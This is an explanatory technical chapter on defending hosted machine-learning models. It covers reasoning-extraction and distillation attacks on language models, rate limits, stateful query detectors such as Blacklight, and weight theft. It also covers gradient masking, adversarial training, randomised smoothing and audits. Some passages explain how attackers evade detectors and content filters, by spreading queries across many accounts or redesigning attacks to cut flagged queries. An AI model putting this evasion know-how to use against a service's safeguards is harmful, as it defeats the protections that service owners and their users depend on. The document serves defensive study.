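A service that hides a model's reasoning must also stop users from extracting it later. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran this test itself, and because it changed both the model and the safeguards, the figures don't show how much any one measure contributed.

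Anthropic reported similar progress in October 2026, after accusing three Chinese companies in February of copying Claude. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower".

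*Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, describes three kinds of measure Anthropic has taken. The first restricts what users can do with hidden reasoning. On two recent models, API accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain parts of the earlier context. Older models with weaker protection can't read reasoning produced by newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. The second measure is a pair of classifiers that look for attempts to extract the reasoning, including requests to translate it into another language. The third links suspicious accounts so that Anthropic can ban them together.

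These measures also inconvenience honest customers. Some had to adapt their software, and Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate users. The company puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the filters could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive but could annoy customers blocked by mistake.

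Anthropic counted the reasoning tokens that copiers extracted on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the result. The count can't show whether the copiers moved to other providers, and it presumably misses any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. Because the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, the fall in the count doesn't isolate the effect of withholding reasoning. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

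Both companies' figures are about copying, and neither company reports that evasion became harder. Withholding reasoning also does nothing to stop images prepared entirely on public models, such as those that fooled GPT-4o.

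## Limiting and monitoring queries

The owner of a hosted model sees every query and can delay it, charge for it or refuse to answer. The NCSC recommends logging the content of queries and details such as how often they arrive. It says that attackers who query a model repeatedly often send their queries much faster than ordinary users do. Logs also let the owner investigate an attack that nobody noticed at the time.

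### Rate limits, prices and identity checks

Suppose the illustrative service, which charges $1 per thousand queries, limits each account to 1,000 queries a day. The table shows how long the attacks from earlier sections would take under that limit.

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image prepared on a public model | 1 | Immediate | 1 |
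| Square Attack, any wrong class | 227 | Same day | 1 |
| Substitute for a digit classifier | 800 | Same day | 1 |
| NES, chosen class | 24,780 | 25 days | 25 |
| NES, label only, chosen class | 2.7 million | 7.4 years | 2,700 |

The rate limit doesn't affect the first three attacks. It slows the other two, but only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts. An identity check, such as a verified phone number or credit card, makes each account more expensive. If a verified account costs $5, an attacker who wants to finish within a day would pay $125 for accounts on top of $25 for queries with the NES attack, and $13,500 on top of $2,700 with the label-only version. An attack that needs one query would cost only $5 more, although someone who has given their real name may be less willing to try it.

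Higher prices hurt honest customers more than they hurt most attackers. If the owner raises the price tenfold, Square Attack costs $2.27 per image instead of 23 cents, while a customer who sends a million images a month pays $10,000 instead of $1,000. A fairer approach is to give new accounts a low query limit and raise it for customers who can explain why they need more.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

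A rate limit applies regardless of what the queries contain. Most query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which few honest customers do. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each new query with a record of earlier ones.

In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, described a detector that works in four steps:

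1. **Encode the query.** A small neural network turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copy, and different lists to unrelated pictures.
2. **Find its neighbours.** The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one.
3. **Average the distances.** It calculates how far the new list is from those 50 on average.
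4. **Apply a threshold.** If the average is too small, the detector flags the account, and the owner can ban it.

If E is the encoder and x₁, …, x₅₀ are the nearest earlier queries, the detector flags a query x when

(1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ.

The researchers set the threshold τ so that 0.1% of the training pictures would cause a false alarm if someone sent them all as queries in random order.

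The toy model shows which attacks this catches. Suppose its detector uses ordinary distance, two neighbours instead of 50, and a threshold of 0.1. An attacker who estimates the gradient at (1, 1, 1) by finite differences sends six inputs that are all within 0.02 of each other, so the third one raises an alarm. To copy the model, an attacker instead sends (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These are at least 1 apart, so none of them raises an alarm.

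Some copying methods are easier to spot than others. Papernot's method, for example, makes each new query by slightly altering an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions stateful defences against this kind of copying.

#### Results and storage costs

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two label-only attacks that tried to make the model output a chosen class. They let the attacks continue after each alarm, as if the attacker had opened a new account. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, NES after an average of 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms, and the Boundary Attack after an average of 14,720 queries and 288 alarms. An attacker who loses an account at each alarm would therefore need about 288 accounts to alter one picture with the Boundary Attack.

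Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. This is the highest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the account's record after each alarm. A short attack can therefore finish before the first alarm. Square Attack, for example, used a median of only 24 queries on Inception-v3.

The researchers then tried to evade their own detector by making the queries look less alike. Their best attack still set off 97 alarms on average and succeeded 76% of the time. Another attack, which used a substitute model, set off 82 alarms but succeeded only 14% of the time.

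Storage is cheap because the detector keeps the encoded lists instead of the pictures. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 queries a minute, one customer could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Storing a list for each query would take 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month at the prices of the time, and most customers would need far less.

An attacker could try to avoid bans by waiting for the service to delete old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, the attack that set off 97 alarms would take more than a year. If it instead keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out old ones by submitting unrelated pictures, but Chen and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to $1,500.

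They also suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account. If the ban is immediate, attackers can tell which query gave them away, which helps them learn how the detector works.

### Blacklight: fingerprints across accounts

A detector that looks at each account separately misses similarities between queries from different accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from every account. Comparing whole pictures would be too slow, since checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints of the pictures instead.

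Blacklight first rounds the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then turns every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger pictures) into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same run but can't practically be reversed. It mixes a secret random value into every hash, so attackers can't calculate the codes themselves. The fingerprint is the top 50 hashes in numerical order. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, Blacklight flags the new query.

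A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs, or about 0.7%, so the image's fingerprint usually stays almost the same.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It caught four of them after an average of two to seven queries and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures caused a false alarm. The fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 GB.

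Blacklight refuses suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, so opening another account doesn't help the attacker. No attack against it succeeded within 100,000 queries. Tested the same way, Chen's detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who kept going succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

That comparison puts Chen's detector at a disadvantage, because it could never flag more than about one query in 51. The detector was meant to make attackers pay for new accounts, but the test assumed that they already had plenty. Chen's approach may still deter attackers if accounts are expensive, but the owner needs something like Blacklight if they are almost free.

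### What a 0.1% false-alarm rate means

The target false-alarm rate for both detectors was about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million legitimate queries a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. If attackers sent another 1,000 queries and the detector caught them all, only one alarm in 11 would be real.

The NCSC wants people to review behaviour that automatic systems flag. At one minute per alarm, reviewing 10,000 alarms would take 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people.

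Banning an account at its first alarm would be worse. If false alarms are independent, an honest customer who sends 100 queries a day has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

The owner can instead refuse a single suspicious query, slow the account after several alarms, and have a person review it before any ban. Suppose an account goes to review after ten alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries a day has about a one in nine million chance of being sent to review on any given day. Blacklight flags most of the queries in an attack, so an attacker would usually reach ten alarms quickly.

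In practice, however, false alarms are not independent. A security company that uploads pictures from a fixed camera sends thousands of nearly identical images, and could set off ten alarms in a minute. False alarms can also occur when an app resends a picture after losing its connection, or when several customers upload the same popular photograph. If the service always gives exact copies the same answer, the owner can leave them out of the count, because an attacker learns nothing new from them.

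### How newer detectors have fared

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), adaptive attackers defeated the published detectors. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tried to build a stronger detector with fewer false alarms.

Their detector first groups similar queries, using secret random values to make this step harder to fool. It then checks how the model's scores change within each group. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The researchers expected no such pattern in similar pictures from honest customers. They used the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether scores close together in the sequence were related.

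They mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives average results over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false-positive rate | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
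| New detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the benign pictures. Retuning it removed the false alarms but let through a third to almost half of the attack queries. The new detector did better on both measures. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can check the scores, and it identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

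Even so, a 6% false-positive rate would produce 600,000 alarms on 10 million honest queries. Camera stills probably make up a smaller share of a typical service's queries than they did in this test, so its false-positive rate should be lower. But some honest sequences may also drift, for example when a camera films a street as night falls.

Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstood an adaptive attack. An owner should treat this result with caution, because Blacklight also did well against adaptive attackers in its creators' own tests. The owner should test any detector against attackers who know how it works and on a sample of the service's own traffic.

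### When some queries cost more than others

A service that screens uploads for banned content can also use refused uploads as a signal. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past the filter will usually have many versions of it refused along the way, and each refusal may bring the account closer to suspension.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these refused queries separately. They call a query "flagged" if the model puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows. The attacker's cost is

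Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number flagged, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that Facebook's published rules let users upload 1,000 photographs to one album, but banned them from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. From rules like these, the researchers estimate that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as harmful to an attacker as an ordinary one.

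The table compares label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with each picture's original class treated as forbidden. All the attacks reached the same median straight-line distance from the original picture. OPT and Sign-OPT are older attacks that measure the distance to the classifier's decision boundary in different directions.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
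| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 |

The original attacks rank in the same order by total queries as by flagged queries. The order changes when attacks are redesigned to avoid flagged queries. Attacks usually find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, which puts about half of the queries on the forbidden side, where they are flagged. The redesigned attack approaches from the permitted side in small steps, so each search needs only one flagged query. With this change, OPT moves from last place to ahead of HopSkipJump on flagged queries, but it needs far more queries overall.

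With the figures in the table, redesigned OPT is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is within the researchers' estimated range, but a strict rate limit would make 1.7 million queries impractical.

A redesigned version of another attack, RayS, is a more realistic threat. The researchers tested it on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images, allowing visible changes to the pictures. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The detector's API didn't penalise flagged queries, but if a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attacker would need about 12 accounts with the redesigned version instead of 25 with the original.

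An owner who screens content should limit the number of refused queries as well as the total number of queries. This doesn't work for a general image-labelling service, where no answer is forbidden and so there are no refusals to count.

### Many accounts and very few queries

Attackers can avoid Chen's detector by sending no more than 50 queries from each account. The Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries would then take 295 accounts, about as many as the attacker would otherwise lose to bans. At $5 per account, one altered picture would cost about $1,475, but at five cents it would cost about $15. The detector's protection therefore depends on how well the service checks the identity of people opening accounts. The distillation campaigns against Claude, which used about 24,000 accounts, show that some attackers can open accounts in large numbers.

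Comparing queries across accounts, as Blacklight does, closes this gap within one service. The owner then has to keep a record of every customer's queries, which may include personal data. Encoded lists and hashes reveal less than stored pictures, but the full logs that human reviewers need can reveal much more.

Neither approach detects an attack prepared offline, because the attacker sends only one query and there is no earlier version to match it with. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with training on adversarial examples made on other models. This cut the success rates of two kinds of transfer attack, both aiming for any wrong class, from 74% to 14% and from 59% to 16%. It also raised the error rate on normal pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

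The filter flags each failed upload in a transfer attack, although Debenedetti and colleagues describe these attacks as perfectly stealthy. If 5% of prepared pictures get through and the attempts are independent, an attacker can expect an average of 19 refusals before the first success. With a limit of seven refusals per account, that would use up two accounts and five of the seven refusals allowed on a third.

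## Testing the model as if nothing were hidden

Query limits, withheld scores and private weights protect a model only while attackers have no more access than an ordinary customer. An intruder or a dishonest employee can quickly gain more, including a full copy of the model. The owner should therefore test the model against someone who has such a copy, by attacking it with full access to the weights.

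### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is short and easy to change.

Secrecy still has value under Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can use a sound cipher and also keep the design secret. But if security has to depend on a secret, that secret should be easy to replace.

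By that standard, a model's weights are a poor secret. A typical encryption key is 16 bytes long, while the 25 million parameters of ResNet-50 take up about 100 MB. An administrator can replace a leaked key in minutes, but the owner of a leaked model has to train another. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An image classifier costs far less, but retraining and testing it still takes much longer than changing a key.

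A new key also has nothing in common with the old one, whereas a new model may have much the same weaknesses as its predecessor. Suppose the toy model leaks and the owner trains a successor with weights (0.4, −1.2, 1.8) and b = −0.5. Every number has changed, but the weights have the same signs. The successor scores (1, 1, 1) at 0.5, as before, and scores the old adversarial example, (0.85, 1.15, 0.85), at −0.01, so the old attack still works.

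Retraining alone would have given Gmail's file scanner only limited protection, because Nasr and colleagues' attacks transferred well between separately trained models of the same design when the researchers used several substitute models. An owner who retrains after a leak should therefore also change the data or the training method, and check whether the old adversarial examples still work.

A few secrets in a hosted service can be replaced if they are stolen, like cryptographic keys. Blacklight, for example, mixes a secret random value into its fingerprints. The owner can replace that value in minutes, but the detector then can't match new queries with its old records.

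### How weights get out

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of an advanced model. The methods range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in, and include copying the model through its answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Only eight seemed out of reach for attackers in the lower three of RAND's five capability levels.

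The experts disagreed about some methods, such as side-channel attacks, which measure a machine's timing or emissions, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND warns that the most capable intruders often go undetected for years, so an owner may keep relying on a secret that has already leaked.

RAND's study deals mainly with large language models, whose weights can take up terabytes. According to RAND, this makes copying easier to notice and prevent. Owners of small classifiers don't have that advantage, since 100 MB fits on any memory stick. They can still follow RAND's suggestion to give staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights, since most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights in full.

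What people know about a model is harder to contain than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, point out that weights can stay on a few secured servers, but techniques and design know-how are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They list 44 ways this knowledge can leak, including casual remarks and conference talks. Some of it would help a grey-box attacker choose a substitute model, even if the weights never left the servers.

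Two recent criminal cases involve know-how of this kind. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. The trade secrets covered the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that a former engineer is accused of hiding a recorder behind a television to capture confidential talk about OpenAI's technology. No court has yet decided the second case, and neither report mentions stolen weights.

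#### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In November it confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

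A second intrusion had happened in between. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach those machines on 24 October. The reports differ on when the models were exposed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* links the partly built models to the first breach, while 林's account suggests that the damage to customers' data grew with the second.

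Incomplete weights may not be enough to run a model, and none of the three reports describes an evasion attack that used them. The case still matters to anyone who rents hosting, because those customers had kept their weights off their users' devices but still depended on Fireworks and a supplier it had chosen to keep the weights secret. Owners should ask a hosting company who else can reach the weights and how soon it would tell them about a breach.

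Complete models have leaked before. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Intruders can also reach a model without taking its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had gained access to a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing its location. People who get in this way can send queries, possibly with looser limits than a paying customer has, but they still can't compute a gradient.

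### Gradient masking

Testing a model with full access to its weights can still make it look safer than it is. Some defences cause gradient masking, meaning they make the gradient useless without moving the boundary between classes. A standard white-box attack then fails, even though the adversarial examples all still exist.

Suppose the toy model turns its score into a probability with a much steeper curve than before:

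p = 1 / (1 + e^(−100·f(x))).

At (1, 1, 1), where f is 0.5, p differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer working at ordinary precision stores p as exactly 1 and calculates its gradient as zero. An attack program that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in and reports failure. But p still crosses one half exactly where f crosses zero, so (0.85, 1.15, 0.85) still changes the class.

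A tester who reads the code can get round this in one line, by taking the gradient of f instead of p. Other kinds of masking need slightly different adaptations:

- If the model rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tester runs the model with the rounding but calculates the gradient as if it weren't there.
- If the model adds random noise, any single gradient is unreliable. The tester averages the gradients from many runs.

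Square Attack and Papernot's substitute attack both beat white-box attacks on some of the models described earlier, which shows that a white-box attack can give misleading results if it isn't adapted to the defence. An attacker with full knowledge can also run black-box attacks, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is not yet a proper test. The tester should also try a very large ε, because an attack that fails even when it may replace the whole picture is itself faulty.

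These lessons only partly carry over to a hosted model. Outsiders can't read the code or take the gradient of f, so they can't use the tester's adaptations. They have to get the same information through queries or find a good substitute. In that sense, hosting hides the gradient better than masking does. But masking adds almost no protection to a hosted model, since outsiders never had the gradient, and it may lead the owner to believe that the model would still resist attacks if it leaked.

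### The case for planning around ordinary attackers

Some researchers think white-box tests assume an attacker few services will ever face. This view has considerable merit, since the phishers and fraudsters described earlier used crude tricks instead of gradients. If an owner's likely opponents are people like these, testing against an attacker who has the weights may be a distraction.

Defending against an informed attacker also makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. In the ImageNet comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under the best transfer attack by 36.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy on normal photographs by 17.4 points. At that rate, a service that classifies a million normal photographs a day would make 174,000 more mistakes daily.

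Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If a fraction a of all inputs are attacks and every mistake costs the same, the two models do equally well when

17.4 × (1 − a) = 36.2 × a,

which gives a ≈ 0.32. Attacks would have to make up about a third of the traffic before the defended model made fewer mistakes overall. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, a successful attack has to do about 480 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is unlikely for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but quite possible for one that checks identity documents.

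This is a strong argument against always deploying the most robust model, but a much weaker one against testing with full knowledge, because a test doesn't change the model and takes only computing time. An owner can run the white-box test, see a bad result, and still keep the more accurate model because an attack would do the service little harm. White-box results also tend to stay useful longer. A better query attack can make last year's query count obsolete, but any weakness it reveals is one that a thorough white-box attack would already have found.

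#### A defence tested only from outside

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send any valid input and sees only the label. Its method, RESSAP, replaces one classifier with several. It ranks features higher the more the original model relies on them and the less its accuracy changes when they are slightly and randomly altered. It then trains each new classifier on a different set of high-ranking features, with noise added to the data. For every query, it picks some of the classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities.

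The researchers tested it on 600 artificial examples with ten features each. They used ten classifiers and picked about a third of them for each query. The attack changed the features in chosen directions and found the boundary by repeatedly halving the search range.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier (a support vector machine) | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
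| RESSAP without noise in training | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| RESSAP without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% |

The attack also needed more queries against full RESSAP than against the original classifier in 78.08% of cases. Fixing the choice of classifiers raised the attack's success by only about three percentage points, so most of the protection evidently doesn't come from randomness.

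Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the ensemble. They acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they haven't compared RESSAP with other robust designs. The attack they used was designed for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. When the answer is partly random, one misleading reply can send the search to the wrong half of the line. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the attack's limitations rather than the model's robustness, as happens with gradient masking.

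An informed attacker could do more than this attack did. If RESSAP picks three classifiers out of ten, there are only 120 possible combinations, and someone with a copy can check an input against all of them before sending it. An input that fools only 30% of the combinations may still be enough. If the service makes a fresh random choice each time, an attacker who sends that input five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. RESSAP may resist these attacks, but the 32.49% figure comes from one outside attacker on one small artificial task.

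### Defences that don't need the model to be secret

#### Adversarial training

The goal of adversarial training is to find parameters θ that minimise the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here J is the training error, as in the gradient-sign method. At each step, the trainer finds the change within the budget that raises the error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered input. The search uses the model's current weights, so the model is trained against an attacker who knows them. If the search takes ten gradient steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

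For a linear model, the worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training favours weights that are small compared with the scores they produce. Suppose it gives the toy model weights of (0.5, −0.2, 0.8) and b = −0.6. The input (1, 1, 1) still scores 0.5, but the absolute values now add up to 1.5 instead of 3.5. Changing each feature by 0.15 lowers the score only to 0.275, and flipping the class takes a change of 0.333 per feature. Even an attacker who knows the weights can't flip this input's class with changes of 0.15 or less.

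The same example shows how the new model loses accuracy. The original model gave (0, 0, 0.6) a score of 0.2 and classified it as "positive" because of its third feature. The new model relies less on that feature, scores the input at −0.12 and classifies it as "negative". If "positive" was correct, an honest user now gets a wrong answer.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 points on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues measured accuracies of 68.8% and 36.2% under transfer attacks. These are upper limits on the models' accuracy against an informed attacker with the same budget, because that attacker could use all the same transfer attacks and others.

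Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. A model trained on small changes to every pixel may still fail on a cropped or partly covered picture.

#### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, does guarantee a level of robustness. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues credit Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with showing this in 2019.

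The service adds normally distributed noise of size σ to each feature, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common class. Write p for the share of noisy copies that get the winning class, in a model with two classes. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but a small move leaves most of the cloud where it was, so p can't fall suddenly. After a change of straight-line length r, the share is still at least

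Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The winning class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that r must be less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In the toy model with σ = 0.25, about 80.9% of the noisy copies of (1, 1, 1) are "positive". Φ⁻¹(0.809) is about 0.87, so R is about 0.218, which equals the straight-line distance to the boundary. The gradient-sign attack succeeds because it changes three features by 0.15 each, a straight-line distance of about 0.26, which is more than R. For a deep network, R is usually shorter than the true distance to the boundary, but the guarantee holds for any network, even if the attacker knows every weight, because the proof depends only on the noise.

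The service has to estimate p from a sample. To have 99.9% confidence with 1,000 copies, it must assume p is about 77% instead of 80.9%, which reduces R to about 0.18. Every certified answer also requires 1,000 runs of the model.

A larger σ can give a larger guarantee but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. For pictures with colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 means noise of about 64 brightness levels out of 255. At that noise level, R can't exceed about 0.62, even if all 1,000 copies agree. An attacker who changes every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.05, the limit in many of the earlier tests, moves it a straight-line distance of 19.4. A guarantee covering that distance would need noise about eight times as large as the full range of colours, which would leave nothing to recognise. Smoothing therefore suits inputs with few features, or attackers who can make only very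 small changes.

### The order of tests

The owner should use the same set of correctly classified inputs, the same budget ε and the same definition of success in every test. Each test then removes some of the attacker's knowledge or access.

1. Attack with the weights. Repeat small gradient steps from several random starting points, and adapt the attack to any rounding, noise or pre-processing.
2. Attack with public substitutes only, using the transfer check described earlier.
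3. Attack with queries that return full scores, even if customers never see them. Set a generous limit, such as 10,000 queries per input.
4. Repeat this with queries that return only labels.
5. Attack the full service from an ordinary account, with its rounding, rate limits and stateful detection switched on. Let the tester combine methods, beginning with examples prepared on substitutes, since those need the fewest queries.

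An attacker with the weights can also run every attack in the later tests. After the last test, the owner should therefore recalculate the first figure, counting an input as beaten if any of the five attacks beat it. If this raises the figure much, the white-box attack was too weak and needs more work.

The results below are invented. Model A trained only on attacks from public models, and Model B had ordinary adversarial training. Each row after the first shows the share of 1,000 correctly classified pictures on which an attack succeeded.

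| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 94% | 86% |
| 1. Weights known | 98% | 48% |
| 2. Public substitutes | 12% | 20% |
| 3. Score queries | 90% | 42% |
| 4. Label-only queries | 60% | 35% |
| 5. Full service | 15% | 22% |
| Gap between tests 1 and 5 | 83 points | 26 points |

If the weights leak, the attack success rate rises from 15% to 98% for Model A and from 22% to 48% for Model B. The increase measures how much protection the owner would lose. In Model A, 83 of every 100 pictures are safe only because attackers lack the weights, see no scores and can't send many queries. An owner who ran only the last test would choose Model A, because it is more accurate and, in that test, harder to fool.

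The rows in between show that hiding Model A's weights while returning full scores stops only eight of the 98 attacks. Withholding the scores stops another 30, and the remaining restrictions stop 45 more. An owner who gave a business partner full scores and unlimited queries would lose most of Model A's protection, even though the weights never left the server.

The choice between the models then depends on how likely a leak is. If q is the chance that the weights leak while the model is in use, and attackers would exploit the leak fully, the two attack rates are equal when

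15(1 − q) + 98q = 22(1 − q) + 48q.

This gives q = 7/57, or about 12%. If a leak is more likely than that, Model B is the safer choice. The calculation leaves out Model B's extra mistakes on normal pictures, so an owner who cares about those should require a higher chance of a leak before switching to it. The owner should also use enough pictures, because the difference between 15% and 22% is well beyond chance with 1,000 pictures but could easily be luck with 100.

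### Letting auditors in

The secrecy that slows attackers also limits independent testers. A regulator or hospital that wants to check a supplier's model usually has the same API access as everyone else. It can try public substitutes and send queries within the service's limits, but it can't run the first test. In the invented example, it would see 15% and 22% and recommend Model A. It also couldn't tell whether a low figure came from a robust model or a strict rate limit.

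Controlled access is better than having the owner publish its own white-box results, which outsiders would have to take on trust. The auditor runs the attacks on the owner's machines, through an interface that returns gradients but doesn't let anyone copy the weights file. This extends to auditors the kind of restricted interface that RAND recommends for staff. Nasr and colleagues' work with Google on Gmail shows that outsiders and an owner can cooperate on such tests.

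Gradients still reveal a lot about the model. For a linear model, a single gradient is the complete list of weights, so the interface can't protect them and the owner has to rely on a contract. For a large network, the owner can log the auditor's requests and limit them to the agreed test inputs. An owner who picks the auditor and can veto publication may suppress a bad result, so the two sides should agree in advance on what the auditor may publish. The auditor should also send a sample of inputs to both the test copy and the public service and compare the answers, to check that customers are using the model that passed the audit.
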